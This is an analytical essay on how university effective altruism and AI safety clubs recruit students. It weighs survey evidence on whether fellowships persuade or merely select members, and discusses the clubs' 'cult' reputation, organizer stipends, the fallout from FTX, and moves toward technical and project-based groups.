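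Banerjee argued that something has probably gone wrong if a student without a background in AI decides after an introductory fellowship that AI safety is the most important issue. Banerjee said the same of any cause outside the mainstream, meaning one that the student wouldn't have considered likely to be the most important before the fellowship.

An unlikely claim needs strong evidence. Take a student who starts with the view that there's a 1 percent chance that AI safety is the most pressing problem. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. Eight weeks of readings chosen by people who already believe the claim probably won't provide that. A student who starts at 20 percent needs evidence that is only four times as likely, and a good syllabus might well provide it.

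So the test depends on how strange the concern seems to an arriving student, and by 2023 it was already less strange than Banerjee implied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed.

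In March 2026, Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came. Of the 89 who answered surveys both before and after, 93 percent already agreed with the statement before Soares began. People who choose to attend a talk with that title aren't typical, and calling something a global priority is a much weaker claim than calling it the most pressing problem. But a student who arrives at college in 2026 has probably heard about the danger before meeting a fellowship facilitator.

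This weakens the test, but the students who failed it may still have had bad reasons, even if their conclusion was true. Someone who picks AI safety in 2026 because it's in the news has reasoned no better than someone who picked it in 2022 to please a facilitator. The same is true of a student who picks climate change because everybody has heard of it, yet that student would pass Banerjee's test. As worry about AI becomes more common, organizers can infer less about a student's reasoning from their answer, so they have to ask how the student reached it.

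Some of those students will say they're trusting other people's judgment, which isn't necessarily bad. Banerjee accepted that everyone has to defer on much of their cause prioritization, but complained that EA groups praised students for comparing causes when few of them did. Banerjee also thought hardly anyone would have "the guts" to admit relying on an organization like 80,000 Hours. Students who know they're deferring can at least ask whether they've picked the right people to trust.

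### The British Columbia surveys

Unlike most clubs, the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Vancouver, has published a measure of what students thought at the start and end of a program. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that 58 people applied to the first term of its technical introductory program and that the club accepted 32. Participants met weekly in small groups to read for an hour and talk for an hour, over a free dinner.

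After the first and last sessions, the students anonymously rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| | After session 1 | After session 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 22 | 16 |
| Share of the 32 accepted | 69% | 50% |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

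The mean rose by 0.28 points and the median didn't change. Josh concluded that the program might have had a modest effect on career plans, but probably not a big one. As a facilitator, Josh hadn't noticed people changing their plans either.

Even the small rise may not reflect anyone changing their mind, because the last survey had six fewer responses than the first. If the 16 people who answered the last survey had all answered the first, and the other six had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the mean would have risen from 3.41 to 3.69 without any student changing their answer. If the missing six were instead the keenest students, the program persuaded the others more than the averages suggest. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can check who stopped responding.

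The sample is also too small to rule out much. If answers typically varied by about one point, the uncertainty range around the 0.28 rise runs from a drop of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.9. The founders have no data from a second term because Josh forgot to repeat the survey.

Still, this doesn't fit well with the idea that a fellowship reliably turns undecided students into AI safety recruits. Josh had given that idea some credence, reasoning that students often think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. He believed AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and was confused when participants didn't seem to agree.

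Lucy and Josh offer several explanations. Paid jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, UBC had few faculty interested in AI safety, and some students had to think about money or their families' expectations. Students may also need months or years to absorb the arguments. Most of these factors would stop someone from changing careers even if they fully accepted the case for AI risk, so the survey, which covered only careers, can't show whether students changed their beliefs.

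The club was also an unusually poor setting for social pressure. It had advertised itself as concerned with bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and the members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered by those who wanted to talk more about present-day harms. The engagement growth model recommended surrounding a few newcomers with committed people, and UBC had roughly the reverse. You'd expect a small shift in views there if students are persuaded mainly by the people around them, but also if most students simply keep the views they came with.

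### Newcomers at a Harvard talk

By contrast, a survey at the March 2026 Harvard talk measured attendees' beliefs before and after the event and matched each person's answers. During the event, which lasted about an hour, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Beforehand, the median respondent gave AI a 40 to 60 percent chance of causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the median answer was 60 to 80 percent.

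The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Good arguments would move newcomers more than experts, who had already heard them. But newcomers would also move more if they were just easier to sway. Kestin and Soares think the rise in people's confidence suggests that they were updating their beliefs and felt they understood the issue more clearly. But newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after a single hour on a subject they barely knew. People who were swept up would also feel that they understood the issue more clearly. Someone who had begun to grasp how much experts disagree might reasonably have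 become less sure.

This study is limited evidence about fellowships, because only four of the 89 people were undergraduates, Soares both spoke at the event and co-authored the study, and people answered the second survey right after the event. Even so, it shows that newcomers' stated beliefs can shift within an hour, while the career plans of UBC's students hardly changed over seven sessions. Banerjee's two fellows had named a top cause, which is closer to a belief than to a career plan, so they could have changed their answer quite easily and later changed it back.

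### Who isn't in the data

Surveys at the end of a program miss the people most likely to have disliked it. The Florida program received 52 applications over two terms. Thirty students came in week one, 23 earned the certificate and 21 filled out the final survey. Those 21 are nearly all the finishers, but only 70 percent of the students who started and 40 percent of the applications.

The Florida organizer listed "dogmatism" among the program's mistakes and admitted to sometimes presenting ideas as more certain than they were. A student who left in week three because of this would have had no chance to mention it in the final survey. The students who finished might not have noticed, since it takes some knowledge of a subject to tell when someone is overstating a claim.

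Tracking careers includes participants who drop out, but it doesn't correct for who applies. BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, looked up the 342 participants in its 2022 alignment course. It estimated that 18 of them were working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. But people who apply for an alignment course already have some interest in alignment, and the field was growing quickly in those years. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't take the course, you can't tell how many of the other 105 would have started working on AI safety anyway.

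The applicants Yale's EA group rejected were a natural set of such people. The group scored the applicants it interviewed and admitted roughly the top 15 each time. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, which McCurdy wrote with Thomas Woodside, compared the interview scores of four groups of fellows with how involved they later became. The correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.10, where 1 would mean the scores ranked people perfectly. Organizers apparently couldn't pick out the students who would become engaged, although they had been trying to.

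This is some evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which an organizer can see at the start who will stay. But each group had at most 17 fellows, and the plausible range for spring 2020 ran from -0.67 to 0.66. A commenter also pointed out that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, because they're all tall. Scores might likewise matter across all applicants but not among those who had done well enough to get in.

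The organizers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved in the group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. They suspected that the fellowship made people more engaged and that rejection discouraged applicants. Another commenter suggested admitting people at random from across the range of scores to separate these effects from students' initial interest.

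### The objection that nobody knows

Some organizers thought the argument went far beyond the evidence. One, who had spent two years building university EA groups, was very skeptical of drawing strong conclusions from one person's experiences and those of their friends. This organizer found the people getting involved smart, curious and good at critical thinking. Before taking the criticism seriously, the organizer wanted evidence on whether new members of groups with pushier methods were less critical of ideas in general than comparable students.

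A related forum post listed several theories that its author thought the EA movement trusted too easily, including the theory that EA was selecting for uncritical people. The author mainly compared them to the claim that higher minimum wages cause unemployment. Economists long believed this because the theory behind it was intuitive and had worked elsewhere, but the author thought better data had since shown them to be wrong. If economists can make that mistake with so much data, the author argued, a hypothetical story about Alice and Bob deserves much less confidence.

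This objection is fair, and it weakens the defenders' case too. Levin's stories about life-changing retreats are anecdotes, and so is the observation that the people who get involved are good critical thinkers. The organizer also started out strongly expecting that changing a group's methods wouldn't affect its epistemics, since most interventions have little or no effect. Someone asked whether this meant that fellowships and retreats, like most educational programs, probably had no effect either. If so, critics would have less to worry about, but funders would have much less reason to pay for the programs.

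In first conversations with new people, the organizer avoided mentioning animal welfare because it reliably put the most people off. The organizer wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving up a tactic that clearly brought more people in. But if nobody has measured what a tactic does to people's thinking, that lack of evidence isn't a reason to keep using it. Higher attendance is easier to see than worse reasoning, so a rule of waiting for evidence will nearly always favor tactics that raise attendance. Some of the complaints also don't depend on effects. Keeping notes on private conversations without asking would be wrong even if it made students think better.

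### A study that could settle more of it

Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit, set a precedent for doing this properly with a randomized trial of an online course. The course lasted about nine weeks and taught EA ideas and effective ways of helping animals. The nonprofit invited 161 of the 321 applicants and turned the rest away. Only 42 completed the whole course, but the analysis included everyone invited who gave usable answers, so it didn't depend on who finished.

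Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports no effect on attitudes six months after people applied, but tentative signs of better career plans. A reanalysis found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. As Animal Advocacy Careers pointed out, applicants may already have had the right attitudes and only needed help finding a suitable career, which is the selection explanation applied to careers advice rather than AI safety fellowships. More people in the control group than in the invited group didn't answer the later survey, so the two sets of respondents may no longer have been comparable.

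EA groups could run something similar without permanently turning anyone away. They would set a basic standard for applicants, then use a lottery to decide who started this term and who waited until the next. Yale had already promised later places to people it couldn't fit in. Before the lottery, every applicant would rank several causes, say how confident they were, and write the best objection they knew to prioritizing AI safety and the best one to prioritizing another cause. Both groups of students would do this again at the end of the term, before the waiting students began.

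Organizers could use the waiting list to measure how much students' views change without a fellowship, and the answers from before the lottery to measure how much of the agreement at the end is due to who stays. In the example with 100 students, those earlier answers would show that 12 of the 20 who remained had favored AI safety from the start.

Separating the effects of social pressure and good arguments is harder. One way is to give another randomly chosen group the same readings to do at home, with no meetings. If the arguments cause most of the change, these students should change their minds about as much as the ones in discussion sections. A larger change among students who met wouldn't prove that they had given in to pressure, because a good discussion can help people understand a reading. The written objections would also help. If students had moved toward AI safety but couldn't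 state the case against it any better than before, something other than careful thought probably moved them. The graders shouldn't know who wrote which answer or when, and some should be skeptics about AI risk.

Groups could also randomly assign students to facilitators who favor different causes. If students did the same readings but kept choosing their own facilitator's preferred cause, such as global health or AI safety, it would be hard to explain the pattern by the quality of the arguments.

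Someone from outside the group should interview everyone who quits, because students may not be frank with an organizer. The study should also pay everyone, including those who quit, to complete the later surveys. A commenter on the animal advocacy trial recommended fairly large rewards because so many people had dropped out of it.

The comparison would need a manageable number of students. If 20 percent of waiting students named AI safety as the top cause, compared with 40 percent of those who had taken the fellowship, about 80 students in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a shift as small as UBC's would take about 200 in each group. No single club is likely to have that many applicants, but CEA's targets for its ten chosen universities total at least 500 students a year completing introductory fellowships, which would require even more applicants.

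## Did these methods hurt the groups' standing on campus?

Fellowships also shaped how students who never joined one saw the clubs. Some of those students thought EA groups were a kind of cult, and organizers were hearing similar comparisons by 2018, well before the financial scandal that damaged EA's name. Nobody has measured how common this view was or how many students it kept away. Most of the reports are about EA groups. AI safety groups drew criticism too, but mainly from academics and the national press.

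### The cult rumor

A friend of Hawking's freely called EA a cult and didn't want to donate to its causes, though as far as Hawking knew, he had never been to an EA event. The friend otherwise sounds like an ideal recruit, since he worked on Bayesian statistics, had an offer from a trading firm and hoped to give some of his income to charity. Hawking heard roughly the same opinion of EA from several other mathematicians at the university. When Hawking was a new student, some people also told him that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income in exchange for joining. That claim distorts a real practice, since EA encourages people to pledge 10 percent of their income to charity.

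This is decent evidence that the rumor was going around one university's mathematicians. It's weaker evidence about recruitment, because the friend hadn't met a pushy facilitator himself, though he may have heard about one. At Columbia, Banerjee heard a rumor that the EA club was a cult, was intrigued, and applied. So the rumor doesn't put everyone off, but the students it did put off are less likely to write about it.

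The closest thing to a count comes from an organizer who had been building groups in Cambridge, England, since 2015 and heard the cult criticism "all the time". At a freshers' fair, where students look over the clubs, a separate group working on a single problem had a table just past the EA one. The people at that table overheard about ten groups of three saying they thought EA was a cult. Those 30 or so students made up 1 to 1.5 percent of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed through the fair.

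The true share could easily have been higher, because people at a busy fair hear only a fraction of what passersby say. If the people at the table heard one such conversation in ten, the share would be 10 to 15 percent. But three friends who joke about a club may not all mean it, and the organizer gave rough numbers from memory.

Another commenter doubted that this mattered much, and didn't want the movement to give up useful tools because of "a few sarcastic teenagers" who had looked at a stall for a few minutes. The commenter would rather hear from capable people who had thought hard about EA and decided against it. The organizer replied that many of the students who made such remarks seemed to have come across EA before, and that more conscientious students would hear the remarks even if they never made any themselves.

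The organizer also thought that the "R rate of gossip" had been below 1 for years. For a disease, R is the average number of people each infected person infects. If each person who hears that EA is a cult tells 0.5 others on average, one student's opinion reaches one other person in total before it dies out. If R is 0.9, it reaches nine, and if R is above 1, it keeps spreading. The organizer feared that R was now near or above 1, because far more people had read about EA online or had a friend who had been to an event.

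The example of Hawking's friend supports the organizer's side of this argument, because he was a capable person who had apparently made up his mind without going to an event. But if the organizer was right about R, the rumor would have spread as EA grew, even if recruiters had not become pushier.

### What looked odd from outside

When the Cambridge organizer asked a couple of friends of friends outside EA what bothered them, one answer was the free books. The clubs gave them away lavishly, and they felt like doctrine because longstanding members of the movement had written them. Someone had made the same complaint to EA London in 2018, comparing the books to free Bibles.

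A recent student thought this criticism was unfair, having collected more than 50 free books at events, including the complete works of Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill. Someone else replied that free books were fine, but that handing them out with the message that this is what's really important was the problem. A Boston group lends its books instead, which is cheaper and implies that the book, unlike scripture, won't be needed once it has been read. Lending also gets people to read. One commenter finished a book in a couple of weeks because the organizer who had lent it was waiting to get it back.

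Membership also seemed to be all or nothing. A friend of Hawking's went to an introductory talk, liked the ideas and ended up in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. She still asks herself what an EA would do when she faces a big ethical question. But she didn't join, because she felt she couldn't be only partly involved. Harold Klapper, a former Harvard fellow, told Scott and Wall-Feng that with a movement "you kind of have to buy into the whole thing", and that this leads to some very strange answers. He had been in conversations about whether to kill all wild animals because their lives are so bad.

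This complaint is the one most clearly linked to how groups measured success. The Cambridge organizer guessed that nobody had come up with less demanding ways to take part because groups were looking for people who would make EA their "all". A club that counts only highly engaged members has little reason to plan anything for someone like Hawking's friend.

Eager invitations put Hawking off as a new student. The local group advertised that anyone could book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about EA and give career advice. This reminded Hawking of student religious groups. None of the people who called EA a cult mentioned scripts or notes on students.

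One commenter thought the best response to nearly all of this criticism was to do good work, and that nobody would complain about how many books EA gave away if it had the world's leaders in global health, pandemic prevention and AI safety. Another broadly agreed but worried that researchers would start choosing projects that impress outsiders. That would be especially harmful in AI safety, where it's hard to tell early on which research is useful.

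### Paying student organizers

Volunteers run most student clubs, but many EA and AI safety organizers received a stipend. Banerjee got "an outrageous amount of money" for leading the Columbia group and came to think that paying organizers so much was a mistake. Banerjee thought that most organizers came from wealthy backgrounds and that the money therefore rarely freed up time they would otherwise have spent on paid work. The money hadn't made Banerjee take the role more seriously either. Banerjee was also sure that the campus newspaper would soon publish a takedown if it found out the amount.

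Banerjee suggested limiting the money to students who needed it. Open Philanthropy, the main source of this funding, was surveying organizers as they left. Banerjee thought the funder should cut pay to about $15 an hour if the survey showed that pay helped somewhat, and stop paying altogether if it showed little or no effect.

Another organizer had the opposite experience. Without pay, organizing had felt like a distraction from more important things, and the organizer felt guilty about the time it took. With pay, the organizer at least doubled their hours on the club and got better at meeting deadlines. The organizer also denied that paying students was odd, since at least two environmental clubs and a few of the larger Christian groups at the same university paid students or interns. The Christian groups are a poor precedent for a club that doesn't want to look like a religion. The organizer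 did think funders could pay somewhat less and get the same results.

Both accounts could be accurate. Stipends add many hours of organizing from a student who would otherwise need a job, but very few from one who would have organized anyway. McCurdy had been in both positions, working several part-time jobs in college until pay made it possible to spend that time on the group, then turning the money down in the last semester. CEA, which offered some stipends of its own, found it hard to check who needed them. It stopped paying them by default and made organizers ask, and it held back part of the money until the end of the semester to make sure they had done the work. By August 2023 it was considering ending the stipends.

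Making organizers ask for funding should reduce waste, but it does less for the groups' image. A student who learns that the person who took her for a walk was paid to do it may wonder whether the interest was sincere, and the size of the stipend won't matter much to her.

The Washington Post had already reported the pay by the time Banerjee predicted an exposé. Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 article also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). According to her article, an undergraduate leader could receive a stipend of up to $80,000 a year. Health insurance could add $14,500, and a group's yearly expenses budget could reach $100,000.

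Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy explained in the comments on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023) that only a student who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000, and that most grants were far smaller. If full-time means 2,000 hours a year, the top rate is $40 an hour, and a student organizing ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would get $12,000 at that rate. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. One American organizer's typical budget was about $7,500, including $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, and $3,000 for the annual retreat.

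That budget wouldn't shock many people, but $12,000 is a lot for running a college club, and it's nearly three times what the same hours would earn at Banerjee's suggested rate. Banerjee was right that the pay would attract attention, but we can't tell from Tiku's story or Gertler's reply whether it changed any student's opinion of a club.

### Newspapers and professors

Student newspapers were mostly kinder. In spring 2023, The Daily Northwestern's *Effective Altruism Northwestern explores what it means to improve the world* (2023) gave a friendly account of Northwestern's club and its seven-week fellowship. Allison Stanger, a professor at Middlebury College in Vermont, isn't an effective altruist and doubts that you can quantify what is meaningful in life. But she praised the members of Middlebury's club for "openly asking other students to prove them wrong" and told Trinkle (2023), in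 *It's time to change the world*, "We need more of that kind of moral debate on campus." Hawking's friend, whose objections went unanswered, had almost the opposite experience.

Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* also describes the group's research and its fellowship of roughly 50 students without any complaint about recruiting. But reporters profiling a club mostly talk to its members, so these articles reveal little about what everyone else thought. Scott and Wall-Feng examined Harvard's EA group more closely and found more mixed feelings. They quoted a student who had told the New Yorker that EA was "a huge trend on campus, seeping into everything".

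They also found that the club had struggled to seem normal from the start. Ben Kuhn, a co-president in its early years, wrote in 2014 that the idea of a club for maximizing the good you do "seemed crazy", and that it was a mistake to let people see that he knew this. CEA's targets and Open Philanthropy's stipends came later, so they can't be why students first found EA strange.

The harshest student headline is from Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, which published *The 'cult' that recruited Oxbridge students… including me* some time after March 2024. The article is mainly about Leaf, a ten-day summer school in 2022 for pupils who hadn't yet started university, so it's only indirect evidence about campus fellowships. Leaf spent more than £2,000 on each participant. About a month after first hearing of EA, the writer, then barely seventeen, asked a group at an EA conference in Berlin whether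 EA was really a cult. Most of them cheerfully agreed that it had a religious streak. The writer suspected that some of Leaf's keenest converts were really after essay prizes and free trips. But the writer also became a vegetarian because of Leaf, still wanted a career that does good, and ended up ambivalent.

Tiku's story was the most damaging coverage of an AI safety group, partly because it quoted the group's own plan. When Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford AI Alignment in 2022, he drew the plan as a tree. A broad group of students was the soil, and the club would "funnel" the most promising ones up the trunk. To guard against "reputational hazards", he wrote, the club would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". In a newspaper, this precaution looked like an attempt to avoid experts who might disagree. Professors who work on AI and doubt the case for catastrophe are also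 well placed to tell students where that case is weak, and a club that doesn't approach them loses both their criticism and their respect.

Most of the critics in Tiku's story objected to the ideas rather than the recruiting. They called the field unscientific and closer to religion than research. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, argued that the field had "hijacked" a conversation that should be about present harms such as biased algorithms, an objection that softer invitations and smaller stipends wouldn't address.

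Two Stanford professors who knew these students well disagreed about the risk from AI. Paul Edwards thought climate change was a bigger threat, and he complained that researchers in the field debated their work on online forums, in "a kind of alternate universe" that cut academics out. Steve Luby found the arguments about AI more persuasive and said you could have genuine concerns without drinking "the EA Kool-Aid". Both had received Open Philanthropy money for a Stanford program on existential risk, so they weren't typical faculty.

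Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, made a similar comparison in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. She said academics had long viewed alignment research with the suspicion you'd feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing the research field, not student clubs, and in the same article she called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Academics' suspicion of the field does help explain why Mukobi worried about professors in 2022, since a club that promotes a field also takes on its reputation.

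### FTX and the other suspects

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. FTX's collapse could account for much of what happened to EA's reputation afterwards, but it can't have started the cult rumor. Hawking was writing six months before the collapse, the comparison with free Bibles dates from 2018, and Banerjee must have heard the Columbia rumor before going to EA Global in July 2022.

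Early surveys found little effect on campus from FTX's collapse. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, most students who answered a survey between November 2022 and February 2023 had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, only 13, or about 6 percent, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA asked university organizers how worried they were about their group's image, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect.

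The organizers could easily have missed the problem, since they mostly meet students who are willing to come. The students' survey could have missed it too, because it asked what students thought EA meant and where they had first heard of it. Someone who learned about EA from a lecture in 2021 and lost all respect for it in November 2022 could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. A commenter proposed asking students directly whether they had concerns or negative opinions about EA, and what those were. This would also have been the simplest way to find out how many minded the recruiting. The survey's summary includes a guess that EA's ties to tech, and its advice to earn a lot in order to donate, put off more people than FTX did.

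Later figures for the movement as a whole looked much worse. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) reports that the EA newsletter gained about 290 subscribers per month before the collapse and lost about 150 per month after it. In early 2022, only one of Google's 19 top searches related to effective altruism was clearly negative. In summer 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight were directly about FTX.

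The timing strongly suggests that FTX's collapse caused the decline, but the collapse also removed funding for outreach, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with reputation. None of these figures are specific to students. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* has no fair comparison for CEA's university groups program, because CEA had narrowed the program to new groups.

A fall in Dutch fellowships shows how hard it is to separate these causes. An organizer in the Netherlands reported that about 291 people completed an introductory fellowship at a university group in 2022 and about 212 did so in 2023, a drop of 27 percent. Broader figures, which add the national course and the online program, go back a year further:

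| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory courses completed | 45 | 402 | 298 | 190 |
| New pledges to give 10 percent of income | | 40 | 36 | 56 |
| New trial pledges | | 35 | 52 | 57 |

The drop in enrollment from 2022 to 2023 may not be due to FTX, because 2022 was an extraordinary year. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, the national organization hired two full-time community builders that February, and the number of university groups went from one to 13. A new group can recruit from every year of students at once, but after that it mostly recruits from new arrivals. If each year's intake includes ten students who would enjoy a fellowship, a new group at a university with three-year degrees could enroll 30 in its first year and only ten in its second, even if its standing hadn't fallen.

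The numbers also kept falling in 2024, by 36 percent, more than a year after FTX collapsed. If the collapse had driven students away, you'd expect the sharper drop to come first. Pushy recruiting could have hurt the groups' standing by then, but there's no direct evidence that it did. Pledges held up, though the organizer attributed this to the large number of people who had joined in earlier years. Some Dutch groups had good standing with their universities. The University of Amsterdam, for example, recognized its EA group and gave it office space.

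Students may also have switched to AI safety. The Dutch totals leave out AI safety courses, and the organizer heard of far less interest in EA programs but "a lot of interest" in AI safety ones. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* also describes relatively high engagement in the country's AI safety groups. Those groups often shared organizers and methods with the EA groups, so if the methods had driven students away, both kinds of group should have suffered.

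Demand stayed strong elsewhere too. Harvard's and MIT's clubs filled their fellowships in the fall of 2022, and by the following summer 100 students had completed Stanford's courses. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. These figures make it hard to argue that recruiting methods ruined the AI safety groups' standing, but ChatGPT made the whole subject more popular, which could have hidden some harm. If interest in AI safety on a campus doubles and a club's reputation puts off a quarter of the interested students, the club still gets 50 percent more applicants than before.

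EA groups still run into hostility, and often can't tell why. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (May 2026), a new organizer described two incidents from the year. About 200 people came to the EA group's stall at a clubs fair, one of them only to tell the organizers that EA helps rich people feel good while they do bad things behind the scenes. Later, another club pulled out of a joint event a few days after advertising it, because its members had raised concerns about EA. The organizer suspected FTX was the cause, but the visitor apparently hadn't mentioned it, and the other club never explained its members' concerns.

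How a group should respond depends on the cause. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, by someone who spent five years on CEA's groups team, argues that FTX was a problem of trust as well as branding. An organization that sees only a branding problem will work on its messaging, when the deeper question is whether people are right to trust it. Similarly, a club that changes its posters because students call it a cult will probably get fewer complaints for a while, but a student who feels pushed in the third week of a fellowship will still tell her friends.

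## Do technical and career clubs avoid the problem?

From 2022 on, organizers and their critics proposed more than cosmetic changes. AI safety could leave EA and form its own movement. Clubs could present alignment as a technical puzzle instead of a moral duty, or have members build things instead of discussing readings. Some people thought organizers should give up on community and simply recruit. Groups have since tried some version of each proposal, and each solves some problems. But organizers still have to decide which students to spend time on, and many of the old problems recur in those decisions.

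### A movement of its own

Banerjee complained that a club devoted to an open question kept producing one answer. The commenter who appears to be MacAskill thought the best solution was for AI safety to have its own movement, since it was now big enough. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements independent of EA, while AI safety had grown largely inside it and might end up "eating EA". If AI safety had its own institutions, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good, and EA would still exist if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in important ways.

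The commenter who had worked with CFAR disagreed, arguing that people like them had come to AI safety through EA's principles, so it made no sense to push their work outside EA. They thought it would be better to put more effort into teaching those principles. Someone else said separation could mean setting up conferences, university groups and local meet-ups for AI safety, which would share most of their people with EA at first and then drift apart. Another commenter worried that this drift could worsen the lack of intellectual diversity that Banerjee had described, since people who disagreed about longtermism at least still went to the same conferences.

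For example, in a single club of 20 students, ten of whom favor AI safety, a student who favors it will find that ten of the other 19 members don't. If the students split into two clubs by cause, everyone else in the AI safety club will agree with her, though nobody has changed their mind. The reply in the thread was that plenty of AI safety people would keep going to EA events. That may be true of professionals, but it is less likely for a sophomore with one free evening a week.

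The best argument for separation came up elsewhere in the discussion. One commenter thought that community building helps AI safety more than it helps global poverty. A donor can pay people to hand out bed nets, but AI safety needs people who will work out for themselves what to do. Another pointed out that this could fill EA with people worried about extinction, even if extinction were the wrong priority, because recruiting is more useful for that cause. A separate AI safety movement can recruit for AI safety openly, and it gives EA groups less reason to do so under another name.

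University AI safety groups have largely separated from EA groups. Their number grew from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years, and many began inside EA groups. CEA created a position to incubate an independent project to support them, and its mentoring program for AI safety organizers moved to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. In July 2025, Kairos also took over Open Philanthropy's funding for these organizers and directed EA groups to CEA.

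The clubs' money and much of their format still come from the same place. *AI safety university groups*, an early guide, recommended an introductory reading group "analogous" to the introductory EA program, which it said had worked for around 50 EA clubs. A student who joins a technical or career club now knows what it is about, which addresses Banerjee's main complaint. But the club has little reason to ask whether she should work on something else, so she has to find that discussion elsewhere.

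### Alignment as an interesting problem

The Harvard and MIT groups' technical pitch reduced a different kind of pressure. A student who thinks interpretability is fun doesn't have to decide what we owe future generations before joining, and she can leave without feeling that she has abandoned them.

The teaching helped with another complaint, because experienced researchers led nearly every section and a student with a good objection had a decent chance of getting an answer. Everyone did the reading during the meeting, so the facilitator couldn't assume that a doubter had skipped it. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the groups also held a debate on the risks and benefits of learning from human feedback, and that people on the different sides began writing a joint summary. In the comments, one organizer said they had openly pitched some student research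 projects as probably not useful for alignment, though good for learning research skills, rather than saying whatever would produce an AI safety researcher.

The drawback is that a student whose problem-set partner invites her to an interesting seminar may not realize that the organizers will count it a success if she changes careers. The groups worded their emails differently for different audiences and asked well-connected members to message their friends directly. This is ordinary publicity, and the name "Harvard AI Safety Team" makes that club's subject clear. The organizers also said that the effects of advanced AI on humanity came up in their programs and social events.

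A technical pitch also attracts people who like the problems but don't accept the reason for working on them. In a comment on the Harvard and MIT update, an organizer at the University of Southern California (USC) wrote that the new group there had combined AGISF with a more technical course, and that students seemed to prefer the technical material, especially the coding. Many members still weren't convinced that AI posed an existential risk this century, so the organizer planned to move the curriculum at least slightly toward that argument.

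Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, came to a similar decision in 2026. It is changing its fellowship to spend more time on strategy and "motivating AI safety" and less on technical problems and papers. It also wants speakers who make the case for the field, since audiences had trouble following talks about individual papers. There's nothing wrong with making the case, since without it students would be working on alignment without knowing why anyone thinks it's urgent. But this change puts persuasion back into the syllabus, and again raises the question of whether students will read any serious critics.

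Moral appeals also persist. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, by the founder of a club at George Washington University, includes a speech telling students in Washington that they are uniquely placed to shape history. The speech ends, "So why aren't you doing anything about it?!?" The founder had become convinced about AI through reading and an online course, before the university had any such club.

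### Projects instead of discussion

A former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group thought discussion groups offered ambitious students too little. One of the group's posters invited people to scan a code to talk about AI. People applied, but not the talented machine learning students the group wanted, and the marketer concluded that such students would rather build their careers than sit around philosophizing.

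The suggested model was ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning club of about 50 students who put in 15 hours a week on courses and projects. It accepted around 7 percent of applicants and paid nobody, including its organizers. Some of its projects became published papers. An AI safety club like this would still want its members to care about the risks, but discussion wouldn't be the main attraction. Organizers could let many students try research and support those who did well, instead of guessing who might be good at it.

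This addresses several complaints. Students get something useful whether or not they end up agreeing with anyone. Hawking's Alice, who disputes assumptions and won't be rushed, could do very well in a club that judges people by their work, because finding flaws in experiments is a large part of research. Bob's enthusiasm would help him less there. Levin later came to a similar view, that clubs should mostly help people learn a lot and get very good at useful things.

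The main objection came from an organizer of a research program in Oxford, who argued that machine learning students want research experience so badly that many will apply whatever the topic. If projects come first, a club can't tell who cares about safety, and it may train people who go on to make AI systems more powerful. The program therefore ran its projects after a round of AGISF.

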